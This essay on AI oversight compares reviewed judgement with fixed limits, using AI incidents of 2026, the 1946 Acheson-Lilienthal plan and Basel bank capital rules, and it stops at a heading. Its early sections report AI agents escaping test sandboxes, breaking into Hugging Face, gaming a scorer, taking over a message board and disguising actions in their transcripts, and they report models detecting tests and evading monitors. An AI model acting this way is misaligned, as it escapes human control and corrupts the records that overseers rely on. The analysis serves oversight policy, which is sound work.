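In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents ran in closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but agents found ways around both barriers and broke into Hugging Face.

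Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were trying to defeat a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

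OpenAI's own account gives the sequence of events.

- **26 May:** By this date agents had used the message board to help them reach the internet during training. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
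- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity crashed the software that hosted the board. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and shut it down. OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed testing the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
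- **19–20 July:** A separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found the connection and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Eight weeks passed between the first observation inside OpenAI and the public disclosure. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand what the message board meant, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

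The intrusion also complicates the case for fixed limits. The barriers around the agents were fixed limits, although they constrained AI systems and not the company itself. The agents got past them by finding previously unknown software flaws. Monitoring then raised alerts, but people failed to act on the early ones. Skill at hacking directly weakens any software limit, though it has less effect on a rule that another government must supply half the chips, at least until the AI systems can take control of those chips remotely.

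The investigation showed that a major incident can stretch outside reviewers. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, for six days in total. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised in the record. The disguises the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

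OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The team took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the team's own estimate. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting and editing, they kept in mind that their work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether companies would invite them.

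### Anna August's case for stronger review

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the auditor Anna August describes being hired by a university to examine a chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar. She found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had already seen this in the access logs and fixed it, but they hadn't documented the incident because no rule required them to. Most organisations she audits don't document such incidents either, so outsiders learn about failures only if the builders choose to tell them.

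She doesn't expect a general pause in AI development, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She instead proposes three legal duties that wouldn't require anyone to slow down.

- Companies would register their most advanced models before deployment.
- They would report incidents within a fixed legal time limit.
- Independent auditors would examine test environments as well as released products.

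The events of 2026 support the third proposal most strongly, because many of the known incidents happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each one, a configuration error had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission while gathering material that METR had requested but not yet read, and the missing set contained the fourth case.

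A reporting deadline would have mattered too. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of it in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. In the Hugging Face case, a three-day deadline starting with the alert of 27 June would have required a report to a regulator by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in, if the law covered near misses. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027, and it would not cover a near miss that harms nobody.

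Registration before deployment looks weaker. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the duty would have covered it only if "deployment" included use inside the company. A reporting deadline also has a gap, because it cannot start until somebody notices the incident. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed US government websites, and that outside researchers at Transluce found the intrusions, which OpenAI had missed despite all its access.

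These duties are fixed in advance. A regulator can check whether a report arrived on time without understanding the model, although somebody must still decide what counts as an incident. But the duties are meant to give reviewers information, so they would support review rather than replace it.

Current US arrangements give reviewers much less. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September sends auditors' reports to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg identified as each company's own board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports. Reuters reported in early December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

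Outside reviewers also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If OpenAI's staff share that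 fear, embedded assessors will learn less from them, whichever side is right about the firings. Clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow them, would remove much of the uncertainty.

### Which failures come from a capability gap

Defenders of review can fairly say that many of these failures had ordinary causes. People lacked access to evidence, kept poor records or had no duty to pass on what they knew, and institutions have repaired problems like these before. Other failures arose because AI systems were becoming too capable for the available methods of checking them. The table sorts the main examples by these two kinds of cause, though a few could fit under either.

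| Failure | Main cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident leaders did not grasp what the message board meant | Missing records and duties | A central log of near misses, with a duty to pass them on |
| On-call staff let the June test continue after an alert | Missing duty | A rule that certain alerts stop a test automatically |
| OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion weeks late | Missing duty | A legal deadline |
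| Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts | Poor records | A complete register of tests with internet access |
| The public cannot check METR's evidence on Anthropic's research | Missing access | A public authority with the right to see everything |
| Investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves | Both | More time, and more reliable AI readers |
| Agents disguised actions in their own transcripts | Mostly capability gap | Logs that agents cannot alter, though subtle disguises may still escape notice |
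| Anthropic's best tests could no longer measure its strongest models | Capability gap | Harder tests, for as long as people can write and mark them |
| Models detect tests and may behave better during them | Capability gap | No settled method |

A model's ability to detect tests is the hardest of these problems to fix with more access, because even an embedded assessor with full access to OpenAI's systems would face it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that sets out the model's safety tests, reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), and also quotes the finding that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

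Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute studied the same behaviour but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. The two explanations have opposite implications for safety.

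A related problem is that there can be too many transcripts for people to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person working full time would need more than 75 years to read them. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as the first four, but that conclusion depends on how reliably Claude judged transcripts from other Claude models, which an overseer can't determine just by paying for more AI reviewers.

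The table contains slightly more ordinary failures than failures of capability, but that count is poor evidence about which kind is more common. Investigators can later find traces of a late report or a missing log, but a model that behaves well only while being tested may leave none. Known failures will therefore lean towards those that institutions can repair, though repairing them is still worthwhile. METR reports that outside testers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March and three weeks attacking OpenAI's later in the year, and found new vulnerabilities both times. Both companies can fix those weaknesses now, but the fixes would not show whether a model had behaved differently because it recognised the test.

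## The 1946 plan to own atomic plants instead of inspecting them

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how an international system could keep atomic energy out of weapons. They began by looking for a way to make inspection work, much as METR and others do for AI today. By March they had decided that inspection could not be the main safeguard, and they proposed that an international body should own the dangerous plants. The United States took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Nobody put the plan into practice, so we can't learn from it how well such a limit holds. We can learn why the consultants moved from inspection to a structural limit, and what happened when governments had to agree on one.

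David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board of consultants. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three company executives. The board visited the bomb plants and worked on the problem almost full-time for seven weeks, according to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee the board advised.

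### Why the board gave up on inspection as the main safeguard

A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, and the peaceful and military processes share most of their steps. This was a problem for the obvious plan in 1946, a treaty in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked that they kept the promise. An inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product.

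*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts rivalry between countries first among its objections to relying on inspection. If any country may mine uranium and run plutonium reactors, its neighbours will suspect it of planning a bomb and will have a reason to start secret programmes of their own. The board thought this would put more pressure on inspectors than any technical skill could withstand.

Inspection would also have been technically demanding. Inspectors would have had to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have needed to know the operations as well as the operators did. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide exactly that kind of discovery. This is an early version of the argument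 that overseers cannot reliably monitor an AI that outmatches them.

Inspection would also have been intrusive. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check accounts, instruments and people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

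The board also doubted that enough capable people would become inspectors. Inspectors had to be as able as the scientists they inspected, but the work was mostly auditing and looking for evidence of bad faith. The board compared it to enforcing Prohibition, and contrasted both with working for the airlines, which attracted talented young people because the industry was growing.

The board said its reasons were primarily political and human, and only partly technical, so the report is limited evidence about AI. Even if inspectors had fully understood every plant, they would still have faced rival governments that distrusted one another, and the board would probably still have rejected inspection alone. Where the board did worry about a capability gap, it proposed to close the gap by making the overseers the best experts in the field.

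### An owner in place of an inspector

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the activities that the board considered safe, such as medical uses of radioactive materials, small research reactors and some power reactors, but they would need licences for the reactors. The board expected about half of all atomic power to come from these licensed plants.

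The Authority was to do its own research because its staff would otherwise soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and because a body that built things would attract better scientists than a police force. The board gave the example of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. It noted that no law of nature required plants to be that large, and that whoever was responsible for preventing atomic war had to be the first to know if smaller ones became possible.

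An Authority with plants all over the world could not defend them against the countries they stood in. The board therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, much as a recent draft treaty for an international AI project would spread its data centres. A country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no decisive advantage, because other countries would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would also warn other countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the seized plants would need at least a year to produce enough bombs to affect a war, and it recommends keeping stockpiles as small as practical.

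### How ownership changes what inspectors check

Ownership by a single body makes inspection much easier. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to follow the ore and find out what each country intends to do with it, whereas if only the Authority may mine uranium, they have to find out whether anyone else is mining it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of any other mine a "red light", whatever the miners say it is for. Likewise, a plutonium reactor in anyone else's hands is itself a violation, so nobody has to prove what its owner meant to do.

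Suppose countries run 50 plutonium reactors and one is secretly supplying a bomb programme. Inspectors catch a guilty plant 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5% of the time. If they inspect all 50, they will raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so only about 27% of their alarms will be real. Few governments would risk a war on evidence like that. Under the board's plan, any national plutonium reactor would be a violation, so inspectors would have no honest national plants to accuse and would only need to confirm that a reactor existed.

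Inspectors would still have to find any hidden reactor. The board accepted the risk that they might miss one because it thought a whole programme, from the mine to the bomb, was too large to conceal.

Inspection therefore stayed in the plan as a secondary safeguard, which the board called "vital". The Authority's geologists would survey the world for uranium, and its engineers would inspect licensed reactors when they visited to give advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country to let the Authority's staff in. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), James Conant and General Leslie Groves, two members of the Acheson committee that sponsored the board, thought it had played down inspection too much.

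In the earlier delegation example, review had a fixed success rate that the cap didn't change. In the 1946 plan, the limit raises that rate because reviewers have an easier question to answer. An overseer who could never judge a country's intentions might still recognise a uranium mine. This gives even people who believe in review a strong reason to use fixed limits alongside it.

### Assumptions that did not last

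Much of what the board classed as safe depended on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with a material that made it useless for bombs but still usable for power. Barnard and colleagues believed that removing that material would take complex installations and considerable skill. A country that took the fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

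Other Americans doubted this almost immediately. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the US plan, told the United Nations that the public had overestimated denaturing. Wu found that, 25 years later, nobody had demonstrated it in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that it is not technically possible. Their claim is slightly too strong for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, although a country with an enrichment plant can enrich it further. The board was wrong about plutonium, because the forms of plutonium that contaminate reactor fuel make a bomb harder to design but don't prevent one.

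Two other assumptions weakened with time. The board expected rich uranium deposits only in a few geological settings, but Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had anticipated it. Enrichment plants also shrank, as the board had warned they might. Gas centrifuges need far less space and electricity than the wartime plants, which makes an enrichment plant easier to hide.

These changes would have damaged different parts of the plan. Without denaturing, the Authority would also have had to take over the power reactors or watch them closely. More uranium and smaller plants would have made violations harder to find, although a mine or plant would have been just as easy to recognise once somebody found it.

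The board expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. It wanted the Authority to keep redrawing that line, and wrote that no agency unable to do so could "deserve confidence". The plan removed most of the expert judgement from checking, but deciding what the limit should cover still required a good deal of it.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Baruch kept the proposed international authority but changed several parts of the plan. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal. The table draws on accounts by Wu and by Zaidi and Dafoe.

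| | Lilienthal's board | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| Who mines uranium | The Authority | Countries or companies, under the Authority's control | Each country |
| Inspection | A secondary safeguard | Free access for the Authority's staff | Vague at first, later periodic visits to declared plants |
| Punishment for violators | Not covered | Swift penalties that no country can veto | National laws, and a Security Council with the veto intact |
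| When the US gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | After control is in place, with no date | Within three months of the treaty |

Baruch thought the board had designed only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed but said absolute security was out of reach. The board had foreseen that a violation would probably lead to war and had left the response to governments. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, so he proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over penalties for atomic violations. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most UN votes, refused.

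Zaidi and Dafoe think the dispute over the veto was beside the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said. Abolishing the veto could not have made reluctant governments fight. Even when a violation is clear, somebody has to be willing to respond, just as the June alert at OpenAI was of little use when staff let the test continue.

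The Soviets objected to much more than the veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. The order of the steps was also a problem, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs until much later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets' only strength in the negotiation was secrecy about their uranium and scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give it up first. The Americans also worried about timing, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

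In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed the plan. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several independent reasons. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, many American officials valued their monopoly, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. If so, the failure is poor evidence against the argument for owning plants, but good evidence that rivals find it hard to agree on a fixed limit when one already has what the limit would take away.

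### The inspectors who came later

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker body that took partial measures. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* explains that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the agency provided the safeguards.

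This was close to the arrangement Lilienthal's board had rejected. Countries may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so inspectors have to find out whether any of it is being diverted to other uses. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment programme was largely about what the programme was for.

Iraq exposed the weakness of this system. It had joined the treaty, and the agency regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned. Few outsiders had expected anyone to revive it. The board had feared that inspectors would miss a method they had never heard of, and Iraq showed that they could also miss a known method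 that experts considered obsolete.

The 1946 plan would not automatically have exposed Iraq's hidden plants. But Iraq also mined some of its own uranium, and that alone would have violated the plan. Wu noted in 1972 that the agency's inspectors focused more on later stages, such as processing and using the fuel, than on mining.

The agency responded in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that strengthens its monitoring. Countries that accept it must report on far more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

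Defenders of review can fairly claim this as a success, since an institution found out why it had failed and fixed much of the problem. However, it took a war to reveal the failure. The repair was also possible because Iraq's scientists had not outmatched the inspectors, who knew enough physics to recognise the programme once they saw it but had lacked the authority to look in the right places.

### Who would have checked the Authority

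The Authority would have known more about atomic energy than any government, and it alone could have studied new explosives. Its overseers would therefore have faced the problem this report examines, supervising a body that knew more than they did. The board suggested that the Security Council might supervise the Authority as congressional committees and the federal budget office supervise US agencies, but left the details to later negotiations.

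This supervision would have been weak by the board's own reasoning. The board had insisted that a controller must know the operations as well as the operators do, and the diplomats on the Security Council could not have known the Authority's work as well as its scientists did.

The plan did place some fixed limits on the Authority, and these look more dependable. The founding charter would settle how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, and the board wanted as much activity as possible to stay in national hands. In its second report, in 1947, the UN commission went further by describing the Authority as a trustee for all the member countries and denying it the power to set policy on where plants and stockpiles should go. The commission also proposed requiring the Authority to get a warrant or special consent for certain inspections. A government could check most of these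 limits without understanding nuclear physics.

They would not have answered the Soviet fear that the Authority would serve the other side. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American". Spreading the plants would have given the Soviet Union some protection, since several would have stood on its territory. But the Soviet Union could still have been outvoted on everything the Authority did, and the Authority's international staff could have shared discoveries with some governments and kept them from others.

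### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history to find lessons for AI, and they list many differences as well as similarities. Private companies develop most AI, and people already use it throughout the economy, whereas governments ran the few atomic plants of the 1940s. The dangers of AI are also less visible than a destroyed city, and compliance is harder to verify. They also warn that this was a single episode and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

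The economic difference matters most for the board's mechanism. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so outlawing every unauthorised mine would have disrupted little legitimate business. Chips have countless lawful uses, and a rule that treated every private data centre as a violation would be far too rigid. A limit for AI would have to target something with few innocent uses, perhaps computing clusters above a certain size. Somebody would have to keep revising that size as developers learned to do more with fewer chips, much as the Authority would have had to keep redrawing its line between safe and dangerous activities.

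Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Any monitoring open enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb Soviet facilities. A limit that is easy to check should reduce this problem, because inspectors need to see less. But the 1946 plan gave up part of that advantage by proposing that an international staff run plants inside each country, which the Soviets found at least as threatening as inspection. A limit on AI would be easier to accept if outsiders could verify it without operating anything themselves.

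Opinions differ on whether an international monopoly is worth trying again. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and considers an international monopoly as an alternative. Signore Galilei draws nearly the opposite lesson from 1946, that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe show that a crisis can turn a radical plan into official policy. They also show that such support may be shallow, since several of the plan's American backers wanted it only on terms that required few sacrifices from their country.

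The timing makes a monopoly on AI harder to set up. In 1946, one country owned almost all the world's large atomic plants, and even then it could not agree with its main rival on how to hand them over. Several competing companies in more than one country already own the equivalent plants for AI.

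## Bank capital rules: a fixed ratio against reviewed risk models

Nobody tried the 1946 plan, but bank supervisors have used both fixed limits and expert review for decades, and economists have measured how banks got around them. Supervisors face a milder version of the problem of overseeing a more capable AI, because banks know more about their risks than supervisors do and gain by understating them.

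### Capital, risk weights and the leverage ratio

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. When loans go bad, shareholders bear the loss first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Banks often prefer to operate with less capital because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue keep their borrowing cheap, and other people bear much of the cost if they fail.

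The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main economies, agrees on minimum capital rules that each country writes into its own law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results, and had to hold capital worth at least 8% of the total. The accord was 30 pages long, and a banker could do the sums with pen and paper. But the groups were crude, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskiest loans within a group.

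The second accord, Basel II, let banks estimate the risk of their own loans. A bank's internal model estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and an official formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. In Germany, supervisors had to review and approve each model first. The bank had to show that it had used the model for at least three years, and then validate it every year.

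The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. The third accord, Basel III, set a minimum of 3%, which works like the cap in the delegation model. To apply the minimum, a supervisor has to know how big the bank is but doesn't have to judge how risky its loans are.

### A bank with 100 in assets

A bank that has lent 100 to companies needs 8 in capital if the standard risk weight of 100% applies. If its model rates the borrowers as safer and supervisors accept a weight of 50%, it needs only 4 for the same loans. The leverage ratio requires 3 in either case.

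| Weight from the bank's model | Capital under the model | Capital under a 3% leverage ratio | Capital under the model with an output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 24% | 1.9 | 3 | 5.8 |

The last column shows a later compromise, the output floor, which stops a bank from using its models to cut its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure.

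A bank has to meet every rule that applies to it, so the leverage ratio matters here only when the model's weight drops below 37.5%. In the bottom row, a loss of 2.5 on the loans would make a bank insolvent if it held only the 1.9 in capital required under the model, but it would survive with the 3 required by the leverage ratio.

If the bank then sells all its loans and buys government bonds with a risk weight of zero, its risk-based requirement falls to zero, but it must still hold 3 in capital under the leverage ratio. A rule that ignores risk is easy to check, but it requires the same capital from a cautious bank as from a reckless one of the same size.

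### Which measure predicted failure

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England compared the two measures using the financial crisis that began in 2007. Of about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted capital ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the other banks, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

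They then repeated the test on about 8,500 mostly small US banks, including 442 that had failed, and got the opposite result. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio did not.

Perhaps the leverage ratio did poorly because risk weights work better for small banks with ordinary loans. But US banks were already subject to a leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets and made the ratio less informative. Another test fits this second explanation better. Haldane and Madouros fitted two models on samples of 1,000 banks and found that, even among the small banks, a single indicator of liquidity predicted failure better than five indicators of a bank's health. If simple measures work well for small banks too, the type of bank doesn't explain the leverage ratio's poor result.

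Few countries outside North America imposed a leverage ratio before the crisis, so many of the large banks had no such limit to work around. The ratio predicted their failures well when most of them had little reason to manipulate it. This is good evidence that total assets are worth measuring, but weaker evidence that a limit based on them would still work once banks had a reason to evade it.

Haldane and Madouros also give a reason why risk models might fail even without cheating. A large bank's models could easily contain several million estimated numbers, while a typical credit model rested on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

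### What banks did with their own models

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a way to separate honest error from bias in banks' risk estimates. German supervisors approved internal models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's risk estimates set its capital requirement for only some of its loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 large ones used internal models. Two of these banks might lend to the same company in the same year, when only one of them could lower its capital requirement by rating the company safe.

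Banks' estimates of default probability were 22 to 29% lower when they affected how much capital the bank had to hold. The comparison is between estimates for the same company in the same year, so a recession or a bad industry can't explain the gap. The loans with lower estimates did not turn out to be safer. In the group that banks rated safest, they estimated that an average of 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, but 0.53% did. Banks held 1.9 in capital for each 100 of unsecured lending in that group (bottom row of the table), while the actual default rate would have required 6.1. Behn and colleagues estimate that, across all loans under approved models, the unsecured part needed €34.7 billion more capital than the rules required, an increase of 76%.

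The banks seem to have known they were understating the risk of some loans, because they charged higher interest on them, and the interest rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. A more innocent explanation is that a bank wins the most business from borrowers whose risk its model happens to underestimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule out that this played a part, but the interest rates make it hard to believe that it was the only cause.

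The bias appeared where supervisors were least likely to notice it. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new system. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform, which had no earlier estimates for comparison. The estimates also relied partly on judgement, for example about the quality of a company's managers, so a bank could leave out bad news without altering the approved model.

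Banks had been using internal models for their trading since the 1990s. A bank reports its value at risk, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared these reports with actual losses at some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. If the reports were accurate, losses would exceed the reported figure about 0.63 times per bank each quarter. The average was 0.54, so the banks appear to have reported honestly over the period as a whole.

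But the breaches were concentrated in bad times, averaging 0.09 a quarter before 2007 and 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Falling markets explain some of this, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital had dropped by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fall, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The link was stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate reports.

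Supervisors can check these models without understanding how they work, by counting breaches. A bank with four or fewer in a year faces no penalty. One with more must hold extra capital, rising to a third more at ten breaches. Banks responded to the threshold. Those just above it, which had already incurred much of the cost, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it.

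Counting is also a slow way to detect a biased model. Suppose a bank understates its risk so that losses exceed the reported figure on two days in 100 instead of one. Over 250 independent trading days, simple probability gives it about a 44% chance of staying under the threshold. An honest bank would have about an 11% chance of being penalised through bad luck. This is a favourable case for the overseer, who gets a new test every day.

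A bank can report less risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data, and that banks with little capital choose less conservative methods.

### Whether better supervisors would have caught it

Behn and colleagues suggest several ordinary reasons why German supervisors missed the bias. The supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and looked at each one separately, so they had few defaults to judge it by, whereas the economists could pool the data from every bank. The supervisors also did not see the interest rates on loans. A defender of review could reasonably reply that someone should have given them the interest rates, which would have been an easy fix.

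More staff might not be enough. Haldane and Madouros calculate that Britain had one regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, yet regulators did not foresee the crisis. The extra supervisors may still have helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. In 2017 the European Central Bank launched a more intensive review programme, with more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' internal models.

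Some people propose that supervisors write the risk models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would learn which borrowers are riskier than the official model estimates and lend to them. They also found a larger gap between reported risk and actual losses where banks had more freedom over their estimates.

Haldane and Madouros would also keep review. They would put the leverage ratio on a more equal footing with risk-based rules, shorten the rulebook, and give a smaller number of experienced supervisors more room for judgement. They think checking thousands of small requirements distracted supervisors from the risks that could destroy a bank.

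### How banks get round a fixed ratio

The simplest way for a bank to game a leverage ratio is to shrink its assets on the day the ratio is measured. Suppose a bank has 3 in capital and normally holds 110 in assets, a leverage ratio of about 2.7%. If it sheds 10 in assets on the last day of the quarter and takes them back the next morning, it reports a ratio of 3%.

Banks have long adjusted their balance sheets to look better on reporting dates. According to Haldane and Madouros, the US began asking banks for reports on surprise dates in 1869 to prevent this. Before its collapse in 2008, Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. Lehman was an investment bank trying to impress investors and rating agencies, and was not subject to the Basel leverage ratio, but the method works equally well against a regulator. After Basel III, some European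 banks cut their short-term lending at the end of each quarter, when their leverage ratio was measured. US banks had less reason to do so because their ratio used average assets over the whole quarter. In 2019 the Basel Committee decided that large banks should also disclose daily averages for this lending.

Supervisors could make that repair without understanding the banks any better, since they only had to measure on more days. Risk-shifting is harder to stop. Suppose a bank has 100 in assets, of which 30 are company loans with a weight of 100% and the rest are government bonds with a weight of zero. The risk-based rule requires 2.4 in capital and the leverage ratio requires 3. The bank could replace 7.5 of its bonds with company loans before the risk-based rule required more than 3. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, the bank could replace all of its bonds without adding capital.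 The obvious remedy is to weight assets by risk, and that reasoning led the Basel Committee to risk weights and eventually to internal models.

Activity can also move outside the rules. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the board hearing that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had limited credit and pushed business towards less regulated firms outside banking. A supervisor might then see every bank comply while the same risks build up elsewhere.

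### The Treasury market in March 2020

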